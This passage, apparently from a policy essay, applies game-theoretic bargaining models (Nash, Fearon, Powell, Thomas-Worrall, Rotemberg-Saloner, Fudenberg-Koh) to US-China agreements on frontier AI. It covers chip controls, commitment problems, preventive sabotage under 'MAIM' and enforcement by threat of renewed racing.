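There is some laboratory evidence for the right-hand column. In *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), its prediction did well against the convention of treating every outside option as a disagreement payoff. However, the theory is sensitive to the bargaining rules. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant in which a party can leave as soon as the other refuses its offer, and there a threat to leave for a poor alternative may succeed. For larger groups, *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (Ray and Vohra, 2024) also treats what some members could obtain by themselves as a limit on the outcome, rather than subtracting it as Nash subtracts disagreement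 payoffs.

Which column fits AI depends on whether an agreement is already in force. Before signing, both countries keep training models while they negotiate, so each gets its race payoff during an impasse. Any increase in a country's race payoff therefore strengthens its bargaining position. Once an agreement is in force and continues to bind the parties while they discuss changes, an impasse leaves them with the existing terms, and racing becomes an outside option. A leader whose race payoff rises from 1 to 2 could have demanded 3.0 before signing, but afterwards it cannot credibly demand more than 2.5.

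This makes signed terms somewhat harder to change, provided the parties keep to them during a dispute. If a country quietly resumes training while asking for better terms, the left-hand column describes its situation again.

Patience also affects the split. In the version where delay reduces each country's payoff, a country that discounts the future at half its rival's rate gets two-thirds of the surplus. In the running example that is 3.0 against 2.0. A government that faces an election, or expects a dangerous system within months, is in a weak position even if it would do as well as its rival in a race.

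### Terms that move only when somebody would leave

If payoffs keep changing after an agreement is signed, the parties need a rule for changing its terms. *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts* by Thomas and Worrall (1988) studies this problem in employment. In its model, a worker wants a steady income, while the firm doesn't mind risk. Either party can break the contract at no cost and trade at the market wage, which goes up and down. For each market wage, there is a range of contract wages at which both parties will stay. Under the best contract that neither party ever wants to break, the contract wage changes only when it falls outside the current range, and then only by enough to bring it back in.

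The table below applies this rule to the running example. With the total fixed at 5, it compares each country's payoff from staying to its payoff from leaving for good. For comparison, the last column shows what A would get if the countries split the surplus afresh in every period.

| Period | A's payoff from leaving | B's payoff from leaving | Shares for A that keep both in | A's share under the contract | A's share if they bargain afresh |
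|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 to 4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 to 4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.75 |

In period 2, A is stronger but still does better by staying, so the terms don't change. In period 3, A could get 3 by leaving, more than its current share, so its share rises to exactly 3. A loses its advantage in period 4, but its share stays at 3 because B still gets 2 from the agreement and would get only 1 by leaving. A's share falls only when B could do better by leaving. The terms therefore depend on past events as well as the current balance of power.

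A stable contract has value because neither side knows which of them will be ahead in a few years. Each agrees not to press its full advantage when it leads, in return for the same restraint from the other. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, examined how much of this mutual insurance survives when neither party can bind itself to pay. If the parties are patient enough, efficient terms eventually protect them completely from changes in who is ahead. If they are less patient, some risk always remains, because the party that is doing well would otherwise leave instead of paying.

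The wage contract depends on patience, which is its main weakness when applied to AI. A government that expects the AI race to be settled within three years has little reason to accept a loss now in return for goodwill in ten. The contract also relies on both sides seeing the same market wage. The value of leaving an AI agreement is not published anywhere, so a country that says it will leave unless it gets 3 may be bluffing. The rule also doesn't help when the two payoffs from leaving add up to more than 5, because then no share keeps both countries in. Even when the total is lower, an adjustment can fail if power is shifting so fast that the stronger party cannot promise to honour the new terms.

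An exit clause writes the value of leaving into the agreement. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, expects countries to want one because their views of AI's risks and benefits will probably change faster than their views in other policy areas. He argues that without one, they become more likely to violate the agreement. A lawful exit with notice also gives the other countries time to offer the departing country just enough to stay, as in the wage contract.

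### Chip controls as bargaining leverage

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. These controls lower what China can expect from a race, which in Nash's framework improves the American position in any talks. Let A be the United States and B be China, and suppose the controls reduce B's payoff from a race by 0.5 and A's by 0.1 because of lost sales. The disagreement payoffs fall from 1 each to 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the surplus grows from 3 to 3.6, and splitting it equally gives A a total of 2.7 and B a total of 2.3. The controls therefore raise A's payoff by 0.2 if the talks succeed and lower it by 0.1 if they fail.

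A could also have reached 2.7 by raising its own race payoff from 1.0 to 1.4, but compliance would then have been harder to enforce. B gets 2.3 in both cases. Under the controls, however, a detected breakout returns B to a race worth only 0.5, so a 33% chance of detection is enough to deter it, against 41% if A has become stronger instead. On this arithmetic, weakening the rival's alternative damages the agreement less than an equal gain in the leader's own strength.

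The size of the effect is uncertain. Gan simulates how long a follower takes to catch up with a leader that has stopped, with a baseline of 12 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months, and cutting the speed of its own research by a quarter adds 1.5; both changes stand in for hardware restrictions. Halving the rate at which the leader's methods spread to the follower adds 2.9 months, so in this simulation slowing leaks gives the leader more time than restricting chips. But this result depends on the follower initially owing 81% of its progress to the leader's methods, a share that follows from Gan's assumptions and that nobody has measured. Gan doesn't estimate the cost or feasibility of any of these policies.

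Controls also weaken over time because they give China a strong reason to build its own chips, and as it succeeds, its disagreement payoff rises again. China can make similar threats, since other countries depend on its rare earth exports. If each side's restrictions lower the other's disagreement payoff by 0.5, the split is equal again, but both are worse off until they sign.

If A ends the controls in exchange for restraint, the chips it sells will stay in China. If the agreement later collapses or comes up for renewal, the disagreement payoffs will be back at 1 each and A's share will fall from 2.7 to 2.5. This is one way to make sense of Amodei's wish to coordinate with China and still keep the controls. Letting Chinese developers rent computing power in data centres that A can switch off would be safer for A, but the offer would be worth less to B because A could withdraw the access.

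### Why a leader holds on and a follower waits

A leader has a similar reason not to share its technology. Suppose the race payoffs are 1.5 for the leader and 0.5 for the follower, so the leader gets 3.0 from the deal and the follower gets 2.0. If the leader helps the follower catch up in exchange for its restraint, the race payoffs become equal and each party gets 2.5 in the next negotiation. The leader loses 0.5 every time they renegotiate, in addition to whatever it gave up to provide the help.

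A pause that freezes the lead avoids this problem and may even be generous to the leader. In the running example, Gan assumes that each country would end up with half the control over AI after a race. If the leader would instead end up with 60%, Gan's formulas give race payoffs of 1.24 for the leader and 0.76 for the follower. A pause that preserves this advantage is worth 2.86 to the leader and 2.14 to the follower, so the leader gains 1.62 by pausing and the follower gains 1.38. Under Nash's solution, the leader would have to pay the follower 0.12 to make the gains equal. With that payment, the detection chance needed to deter the follower would also fall from 43% to 39%.

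The follower may prefer to sign later. Finke thinks the incentives to enter an agreement could depend sensitively on the gap between the leading country and the next, which he puts at about seven months in favour of the United States. With the same race payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5, suppose the follower expects to draw level in a year. If it signs now, it gets 2.0 a year for as long as the agreement lasts. If it waits, it gets 0.5 in the first year and 2.5 a year after that. For an agreement with no end date, waiting is better if the follower values next year's payoff at more than 75% of this year's. If catching up takes two years, that threshold rises to 87%.

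The leader can still persuade the follower to sign. If both countries value next year at 90% of this year, waiting is worth an average of 2.3 a year to the follower and 2.4 to the leader. The total is 4.7, less than the 5 they would share under an immediate agreement. To get the follower to sign, the leader has to offer it at least 0.3 more than today's balance of power would justify, which may be hard to defend at home.

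No such offer exists if both countries are optimistic. Suppose the follower still expects to catch up, but the leader expects its lead to grow until it can claim 3.5. Waiting is then worth 3.3 to the leader and 2.3 to the follower, or 5.6 together. Their forecasts cannot both be right, but as long as each country believes its own, neither will accept what the other is willing to offer now.

### When the stronger side cannot be paid

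Most of these bargains need a way to transfer value from one country to the other, which a plain pause doesn't provide. If A would get 3 from a race, it will refuse a pause worth 2.5, even though B would gladly compensate it for accepting. A deal is possible until A's disagreement payoff reaches 4 if transfers are available, but only until it reaches 2.5 if they aren't. Between those values, the agreement depends on whether B can compensate A.

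AI capability is poorly suited to adjusting the terms of a deal. Countries can divide money or trade concessions as finely as they like, but if strategic advantage comes from being first, they cannot split it 60–40. In Nash's theory, parties can draw lots for an indivisible prize, and he noted that a fair bargain might leave only one of them with any benefit. No government is likely to let a lottery decide who builds the most powerful systems. Unequal caps on computing power come closer to a divisible benefit, because negotiators can set the two limits at almost any ratio, but it is unclear how much advantage a given ratio provides.

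Payments outside AI are easier to divide but harder to trust. In the example, A's share of 3.5 consists of 2.5 from the pause and a payment of 1.0 from B. A will accept only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that B will pay. If B offered 1.5, the most it could offer, A would need only a one-in-three chance of payment, but paying would leave B no better off than in a race. Instalments give B a reason to keep paying, since A can go back to racing if B misses one. This works only while A can restart its programme quickly enough for the threat to matter.

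## Why might the parties fail to renegotiate when power shifts?

When one of two countries grows stronger, it may no longer be content with terms it once accepted. As long as a surplus remains, the two could agree on new terms that leave both better off than a breakdown would. Yet negotiations between states do break down, sometimes into war, even though war leaves less to divide.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how two rational governments can fail to reach a settlement that both prefer to war. Suppose two countries dispute something worth 100. A would win a war 60% of the time, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so both prefer any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70. Fearon argues that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two governments from such a settlement. It isn't enough to show that a government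 expected to gain from fighting, or that no higher authority stopped it.

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" gives two convincing explanations for why states fail to reach a settlement, and one is private information. A government knows its own strength and resolve better than its rival does, and it can get better terms by exaggerating them. Before the war of 1904, Russia underrated the Japanese army. Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and Japan could not explain how it planned to win without making victory less likely. A government with a secret AI system may face a similar problem, since a convincing demonstration could reveal how the system works.

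Fearon's other answer is a commitment problem, in which both sides know of a settlement they prefer to war, but one of them would have reason to break it later. Better information doesn't solve this. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives the example of 1939. After Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of his aims, and war became more likely because the British government would not accept them. Powell argues that disputes over indivisible prizes are commitment problems too. Two countries might both prefer drawing lots to fighting, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result.

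### A promise the stronger country would not keep

Suppose country A leads today and country B is catching up. A could use its lead now, though this would do both countries some damage. To prevent that, B offers A generous terms for many years. But A knows that once B has caught up, it can and will demand better terms for itself. A may therefore use its lead now, even though both countries would prefer B's offer if somebody could enforce it.

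In Fearon's account, neither side has hidden or hostile intentions. The declining country acts because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects to be attacked. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised not to press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but once stronger, it would have had good reason to break that promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

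Either country in an AI race can be the one in decline. The leader is in decline if its rival is catching up. The follower is in decline if the leader's systems are about to speed up the leader's own research, or if the follower has less time to respond even though the visible gap stays the same. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that private information and especially commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

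Powell worked out how large a shift in power has to be. Let *M* be what a country can secure for itself by using its power at a given time, counted over all the years that remain. Let *V* be the value of everything the two countries could share in peace over those years, and δ the weight they give to the next period relative to this one. B will never settle later for less than it can then secure, so the most it can credibly offer A today is *V* − δ*M*<sub>B</sub>(next). A refuses if it can secure more than that by acting now. Rearranged, the condition for a breakdown is

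δ*M*<sub>B</sub>(next) − *M*<sub>B</sub>(now) > *V* − [*M*<sub>A</sub>(now) + *M*<sub>B</sub>(now)].

The agreement fails when the shift in what B can secure for itself is larger than the surplus from peace.

The running example shows the difference between a slow and a fast shift. The two countries share 5 a year for ten years, or 50 in all, and value every year equally. In the first year, A could break out before B could respond. That would give A 3.2 a year and B 0.6 a year, or 32 and 6 over the ten years, so the surplus from peace is 12. From the second year on, B is stronger than before. After a slow shift, B could keep pace with A in a race, which is worth 1.0 a year to B. After a fast shift, B could break out, which is worth 3.2 a year to it.

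| | Slow shift | Fast shift |
|---|---|---|
| What B can secure in years 2 to 10 | 9.0 | 28.8 |
| Shift in what B can secure | 3.0 | 22.8 |
| Surplus from peace | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Most that B can credibly offer A | 41.0 | 21.2 |
| What A gets by breaking out now | 32.0 | 32.0 |

With the slow shift, B can offer A far more than A would get from a breakout. With the fast shift, B cannot offer enough even if it gives A the entire 5 in the first year, because A would get no more than 1.8 a year after that. A therefore breaks out, and B ends up with 6. Both would have done better with a division of 35 for A and 15 for B, but B would have abandoned it in the second year. In this example, A breaks out if B can secure more than 2 a year from the second year on.

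The fast shift would do less damage if it were spread over several years. Suppose B still reaches 3.2 a year, but in equal steps, while the value of a breakout to A falls by the same amounts. If B takes three years to reach that level, it can credibly offer A at most 27.6, and A still breaks out. If B takes five years, the maximum is almost 34, which is enough to prevent a breakout. But B would have to let A have an average of 4.6 out of every 5 until B caught up, and few governments could defend such terms at home.

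Powell's condition also has a simpler form for patient countries that settle matters by force. If fighting destroys a share *d* of what is at stake, a breakdown is certain when the rising country's chance of winning jumps by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). This threshold is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys 20%, but only about 5 points for another use of power that destroys 5%. Less destructive ways to cripple a rival's AI programme could therefore make an agreement harder to renegotiate than the threat of a ruinous war does.

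These calculations assume that everyone knows how power will shift. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* adds a market for government bonds to the standard model and concludes that the most dangerous shifts are improbable but extreme. A sudden AI breakthrough would fit that description better than ordinary economic growth does.

A rising country has a strong interest in limiting its own rise. In the fast case, B gets 6 if A breaks out but could get up to 18 by persuading A to wait. Fearon notes that a rising country may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength. He interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which countries that gained territory let others make matching gains, as an example of this. In an AI agreement, B could try to reassure A by placing some of its new computing power where A can shut it off.

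Domestic politics can prevent a deal that would benefit both countries. Powell considers a governing faction that is more likely to stay in power after winning a conflict than after settling. Such a faction may prefer a large share of a smaller national gain to a small share of a larger one.

### Concessions that change the next negotiation

So far B has grown stronger for reasons outside the agreement, but new terms can also shift power. If B demands a higher cap on its computing power and A agrees, B can train better systems and then make a larger demand. A might therefore refuse even a small change.

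Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, examined this fear with a model in which two states repeatedly divide territory. The more territory a state holds, the better its chances in a war. As long as small transfers change the military odds only slightly, the weaker state gives up territory gradually rather than fighting at once to prevent further losses. Each time, the stronger state demands just as much as its rival will give up without a war.

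The outcome of this process depends on how resources turn into power. If extra territory improves a state's chances of winning a war only a little, the two states usually settle near an equal division. If it improves them a lot, a state that starts with a clear advantage gradually takes all or almost all of the other's territory. War becomes possible when a small concession sharply improves one side's chances, as ceding a mountain pass might. The Winter War began in 1939 after Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected him to use the advantage to demand more.

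The required size of the jump is less certain. In Fearon's model, any jump can lead to war if the states are patient enough, because the losses from a war become negligible next to an endless stream of benefits. Powell changed the model so that war destroys a fixed share of those benefits. The jump must then exceed *d*/(1 − *d*), as before.

AI capability resembles strategic territory because it is both valuable in itself and a source of power. A stronger system can earn money and help with intelligence work, weapons and further AI research. If it speeds up that research considerably, a small advantage grows, and a series of modest concessions could leave the weaker country with very little. Computing power is easy to hand over in small amounts, which should favour gradual adjustment. But a small increase in a cap might be just enough to build a system that can do most AI research without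 people. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, or whether there is one, so a government may treat every increase as if it would cross it.

### Shifts that a country chooses and can hide

A frontier AI programme is a deliberate choice, unlike economic growth, which happens whether or not a government wants to threaten its neighbours. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from decisions to invest in military strength. In their model, peace would prevail if a rival could perfectly observe every investment, because the threat of preventive war would deter the country from investing. When investments can stay hidden, a country may be tempted to build in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence of a secret programme.

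In the running example, A might need little evidence to justify acting against B. Suppose A has kept to a pause and suspects that B is secretly breaking it. If A keeps waiting, it gets 2.5 if B is honest and 0.6 if B is cheating. If A can respond only by resuming the race, which gives it 1.0, it should wait until it is at least 79% sure that B is cheating. Now suppose A can disable B's programme with little loss to itself and still get 2.0, whether or not B was cheating. A should then act once it thinks there is about a 27% chance that B is cheating, even though B would be innocent almost three times out of four. An effective means of prevention therefore makes cheating less attractive but puts an honest country in more danger.

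### Deterring a bid for dominance with sabotage

In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed basing stability on preventive action. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. If any state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project, by means ranging from covert interference to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Because every state would expect this, none would try. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already close to this situation. To keep it stable, they want governments to make clear in advance how they would escalate, build AI infrastructure far from cities and let rivals see into data centres.

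MAIM would change the payoffs within a treaty, though it does not require one. Suppose a disrupted breakout is worth only 0.5 to the country attempting it, less than an ordinary race, because the country loses the project and provokes a hostile response. By the same calculation as for detection, a breakout is then no longer worthwhile once the chance of disruption exceeds 26%. The threat of disruption can work even against a leader whose rivals are too far behind to respond by racing.

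The ability to disrupt a breakout could also replace the promise that a rising country cannot make. In the fast-shift example, A breaks out because B will be able to secure 3.2 a year from the second year on. If A expects to keep at least a 45% chance of disrupting a later breakout by B, B's expected payoff from that breakout falls below 2 a year, and A can wait. If B can also disrupt a breakout by A, acting early becomes less attractive to A.

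This stops working if A expects its ability to disrupt B's project to weaken. Suppose A has a 60% chance of disrupting it this year but only a 20% chance next year, when B will have better defences. B could then expect about 2.7 a year from a later breakout, and A again has a reason to act while it still can. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that AI-driven advances in surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. If AI projects also became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

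An advantage to striking first would make agreement harder. Fearon compares this problem to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the earlier dispute over 100, if whichever country disrupts the other's programme first wins 70% of the time, and each loses 10 in the conflict, then each needs at least 60 from an agreement to refrain from striking. Together they have only 100. Repeated dealings don't help if the loser never recovers. Fearon doubts that this problem often causes wars on its own, noting that Europe's powers had lived at peace with the same military technology before July 1914. He thinks it mostly leaves less room for agreement when something else has already gone wrong.

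### Whether governments could rely on the threat

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a regime of mutual sabotage threats as a possible default and cites earlier campaigns against the nuclear programmes of Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. These cases show that governments will sabotage a technology they fear, though North Korea has nuclear weapons today. They are weak evidence that such threats keep the peace between equally powerful states, because Germany was already at war with the saboteurs, and Iran and North Korea were much weaker than the countries that sabotaged them.

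The same work holds that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's projects and to be able to sabotage them. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that they would see enough, and argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that reliably observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal acknowledges. If Debs and Monteiro are right, this objection is fundamental, because poor visibility tempts countries to cheat and leads their rivals to attack on suspicion. Access to data centres would help, but inspectors who can count chips may still miss a new training method, and the access would also show a rival what to attack.

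Another difficulty is deciding what threshold should trigger sabotage. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI systems improve by degrees, and no single training run marks the start of a bid for dominance. A government that sets its threshold low may have to attack ordinary commercial work, while one that sets it high may find that the system is already helping to defend its owner. The two sides may also set different thresholds, and then sabotage that one regards as enforcement will look to the other like an unprovoked attack. Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

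A government must also be willing to carry out its threat. Suppose A discovers a breakout by B. Returning to the race would give A a payoff of 1.0. Sabotage would give it 1.5 if B accepted the loss, but −3 if B responded with war. A prefers sabotage only if the risk of war is below about 11%. B can therefore weaken the threat by making its own retaliation seem likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors regard physical attacks as a last resort, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count military escalation among the main dangers of deterrence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find deterrence more promising than a race, however, because mutual deterrence slows both sides down.

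Defenders of MAIM reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the pursuit of superintelligence causes the tension, which would exist without their proposal. They argue that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead into an insurmountable advantage, and that stabilising measures could turn the impulse to sabotage into deterrence. On thresholds, they ask whether MAIM can shape how states perceive risk. This test is easier to meet than agreement on an exact line, because a government that doesn't know where the line is may stay well back from it.

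In the fast-shift example, A acts without any doctrine of sabotage, which supports the claim that the danger doesn't depend on MAIM. This doesn't mean that adopting the doctrine would reduce the danger. To make its threat believable, a government has to prepare ways to disable its rival's projects, and the rival cannot tell whether they are meant to punish it for breaking out or to help the government break out itself.

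Deterrence also costs money every year, and Powell shows that a country may fight once to try to eliminate a threat rather than pay for deterrence indefinitely. If surveillance and readiness cost A 0.3 a year, they would cost 3 over ten years. A single act of sabotage that cost 2 would be cheaper, but only if B could not rebuild within those ten years.

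## Can the threat of renewed racing deter cheating?

A country can threaten to resume its own programme if another breaks the agreement. This threat is less drastic than sabotage and easier to believe. One-shot race models leave it out because countries have no chance to respond to cheating. If countries instead choose every year whether to comply, a government tempted to cheat has to weigh one good year against many worse years of renewed racing.

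Suppose the payoffs in the running example are earned every year. Both countries hold back until either one advances, and from the next year on, both race. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. As before, δ is the weight a government gives to the next year relative to this one.

Compliance brings C every year, which is worth C/(1 − δ) in total. Cheating brings T once and R ever after, which is worth T + δR/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that compliance is at least as good when

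C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR,

or, rearranged,

δ ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

The fraction on the right also gave the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. The earlier variable, *q*, was the chance that a cheater ended up with R instead of T, while δ is the share of the cheater's weighted future that it spends racing.

A year is an arbitrary length of time for a violation to go unanswered. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) lets the cheater gain until the other side discovers the violation and responds, a delay he calls the detection lag. Deterrence then depends on how much weight the cheater gives to payoffs that arrive after the lag. The last column below gives the longest lag at which the threat still deters a government that discounts the future at 10% a year.

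| Change | Weight on the next period that deters cheating | Longest lag that deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 11.5 years |
| T rises from 3.2 to 5 | 0.63 | 4.7 years |
| R rises from 1.0 to 2 | 0.58 | 5.4 years |
| Both rise | 0.83 | 1.8 years |

These lags are implausibly long. They rest on the assumption that a cheater who has been ahead for a decade falls back into an ordinary race once its rival responds.

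### When one breakout may settle the contest

Suppose there is a chance *h* that a breakout is decisive. The cheater then gets T every year from then on, whatever its rival does. Otherwise the rival responds in time and both race. The average yearly value of cheating is

(1 − δ)T + δ[*h*T + (1 − *h*)R],

and the condition for deterring it becomes

δ(1 − *h*) ≥ (T − C)/(T − R).

If *h* is 1, the left side is zero and no amount of patience is enough to deter cheating, because a country that has already won has no reason to fear a renewed race.

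At δ = 0.9 with the original payoffs, an agreement can hold if the chance that a breakout is decisive, *h*, is at most 65%. This limit falls to 31% if T rises to 5, to 35% if R rises to 2, and to 7% if both rise. An agreement that could once survive a high *h* may therefore fail after the payoffs shift, even if *h* hasn't changed.

These limits are generous in one respect, because a permanent victory might be worth much more than a temporary lead. If it were worth 10 a year, the threat of renewed racing would not deter a country that put *h* above one in six, however patient the country was. Patience normally helps to keep an agreement in force, but it also makes a permanent victory more attractive.

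### Agreeing to less while the temptation is high

The parties can respond to a greater temptation to cheat by asking less of each other. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) studies this in cartels, which face a similar problem because their members cannot enforce an illegal price agreement in court. In the model, every firm sees how strong demand is before setting its price. A firm that slightly undercuts the others captures the whole market, which is worth more in a boom. The others punish it by pricing competitively in all later periods, and the loss this causes depends on average future demand, not on today's. When the gain from cheating would exceed that loss, the cartel lowers its price until cheating no longer pays, which keeps it together but earns it less than it could make in a boom. The paper finds support for this in the behaviour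 of American railroads in the 1880s, car makers in the 1950s and cement prices.

The same approach can keep an AI agreement in place for a while. If two governments give next year half the weight of this year, cheating in the running example gains a country 0.7 now and loses it 1.5 in weighted future payoffs. If T rises to 5 for a single year, the gain is 2.5, so the agreement breaks down unless the parties relax it. If they relax the limit for that year so that C and T both move 40% of the way towards R, compliance is worth 1.9 and cheating 3.4. The gain from cheating is then 1.5, which equals the future loss and is just small enough for the agreement to hold, and each country still gets nearly twice what a race would give it.

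Loosening the limit fails if T stays at 5. The looser limit then has to apply in later years too, which reduces the future loss from a breakdown in the same proportion as the gain from cheating, so the required weight remains 0.63. In the cartel model, demand in one period doesn't affect demand in the next, so temptation soon returns to normal. A diplomatic crisis might temporarily raise the temptation to break out of an AI agreement, but better training methods raise it permanently. A cartel can also raise its price again after the boom, whereas a country that has trained a stronger model under a looser limit still has the model.

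An agreement sustains cooperation better when the parties can adjust its terms by degrees than when it is all-or-nothing. *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1984), an earlier version of the work, also considers firms that can choose only between the full cartel price and the competitive one. These firms stop cooperating whenever demand is high enough. Because they expect this, they have less to lose by cheating at other times, so they cooperate less often than firms with a full range of prices. A strict pause is closer to this two-price cartel than an adjustable cap is.

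### Would the injured country carry out its threat?

Suppose inspectors catch country B in a breakout that was not decisive. Under the grim trigger, both countries then race forever, for a payoff of 1.0 a year. B could propose that they resume the agreement and return to 2.5 a year, and A would gain by accepting. But if B expects A to forgive a breakout, the threat of a race won't deter B from cheating.

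Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, are sceptical of any agreement that relies on punishments both parties would rather skip. Their test is that an agreement must never lead to a situation that both parties would prefer to replace with another situation the same agreement allows. The grim trigger fails this test because both parties would rather cooperate than race forever.

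A different punishment passes this test. After B cheats, B holds back for a year while A advances, and then both return to the agreement. A gets 3.2 in that year, more than it would get by forgiving B, so it has no reason to skip the punishment. B gets only 0.6 but still accepts, because racing would bring it 1.0 that year and only postpone the punishment. Losing 1.9 next year is enough to deter B from cheating to gain 0.7 this year if δ is at least 0.7/1.9, or about 0.37, which is only slightly more than the grim trigger requires. If T rises to 5, one year of punishment is too little, but two years are enough if δ is at least about 0.75.

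*Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* shows that sufficiently patient players can sustain any reasonable outcome, even when they can renegotiate, if the punisher profits from the punishment. This disproved Joseph Farrell's 1983 conjecture that no cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma would survive renegotiation.

In an AI agreement, however, this punishment could let A break out too. If A might gain a decisive lead during B's year of penance, A may never return to the agreement, and B may prefer to keep racing. A's advance would also create the systems that the agreement was meant to prevent. Payments, or a transfer of computing power that leaves the total under the cap unchanged, could compensate A more safely. But A must gain from them, or it will again be tempted to forgive B's cheating.

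### A longer future also makes the bargaining harder

Fearon argues that governments that care more about the future are easier to hold to an agreement but do not reach one more readily. States have to choose a deal before they can enforce it, and the longer they expect it to last, the more they stand to gain by holding out for better terms.

Suppose countries A and B can choose between two deals. One gives A 3.0 a year and B 2.0, and the other reverses these payoffs. Until one country accepts the deal that is worse for it, both race and get 1.0 a year each. A country that holds out for another year loses 1.0 compared with giving in. If its rival gives in instead, it gains an extra 1.0 a year forever, which is worth 10 at a discount rate of 10%. The loss and the expected gain balance when the rival has a 10% chance per year of giving in. Both countries give in at this rate, so the average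 wait is five years, or ten at a discount rate of 5%.

Five years of racing might leave nothing worth limiting. A higher race payoff lengthens the wait because each side loses less by holding out. If R rises to 1.5, the average wait at a 10% discount rate doubles to ten years.

These waits come from the equilibrium with the most delay. In other equilibria, one side may concede at once. Fearon also limits the parties to two possible deals. In standard bargaining models, parties who can split the gains in any proportion and know each other's minimum terms agree immediately. But when each side is unsure of the other's minimum, holding out can still demonstrate strength, and some models that allow any split also produce long delays.

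Fearon finds that states settle faster when the gains from cooperation will last only a fixed time. A two-year pause should therefore be easier to negotiate than a permanent one, but its parties have less to lose by breaking it.

Studies of past negotiations often find that governments argued about terms and worried little about cheating. Fearon warns that these cases are a skewed sample, because states rarely negotiate seriously over agreements they don't think they can enforce. Where monitoring looks hopeless, he expects vague commitments, talks about how to make monitoring feasible, or no talks at all. The understandings that the United States and China had reached by December 2026 fit this description, though the early stage of a serious negotiation could look the same.

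### When racing risks a disaster for both

In all of these examples, a return to racing gives both countries a low but steady payoff. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing is also dangerous. Two firms can each advance at any speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which might represent progress in research on keeping AI under control, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may jump when a firm crosses the threshold and may keep rising as the firm moves further above it. If the firms pause above the threshold, the danger lasts until the threshold catches up.

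The firms are "pacing" when they advance together along the threshold. Whether they pace depends on how the disaster rate compares with the profit growth they give up by doing so. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's capability increases. If both firms race instead of pacing, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm slows from racing to the threshold's speed while its rival keeps racing, its profit growth falls by (1 − *g*)α. These two quantities separate the three regions of risk. The table uses α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. When the disaster rate rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make a race from the threshold equally costly.

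| Risk | Disaster rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.5 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Middle | 0.5 to 1.0 | Either racing or pacing |
| High | Above 1.0 | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a disaster rate of 0.9, in which a leader at the threshold faces a rival that will race no matter what. Slowing down until the rival catches up is worth 0.340 to the leader, while racing immediately is worth 0.345. The leader therefore races for a 1.5% gain, although slowing down would have led to permanent safety if each firm had expected the other to pace.

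Faster safety research, greater danger and more patience all favour pacing. If the threshold rises at 0.9 instead of 0.5, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because the firms give up less by staying at the threshold. Patience helps because a race may keep growing more dangerous, and a patient firm gives more weight to the future.

When each firm can observe and respond to the other's progress immediately, a cheater never earns T for even one period. Fudenberg and Koh show that, below the high-risk region, the threat of a permanent race can then sustain pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing, so the compliance condition is no stricter than the participation condition.

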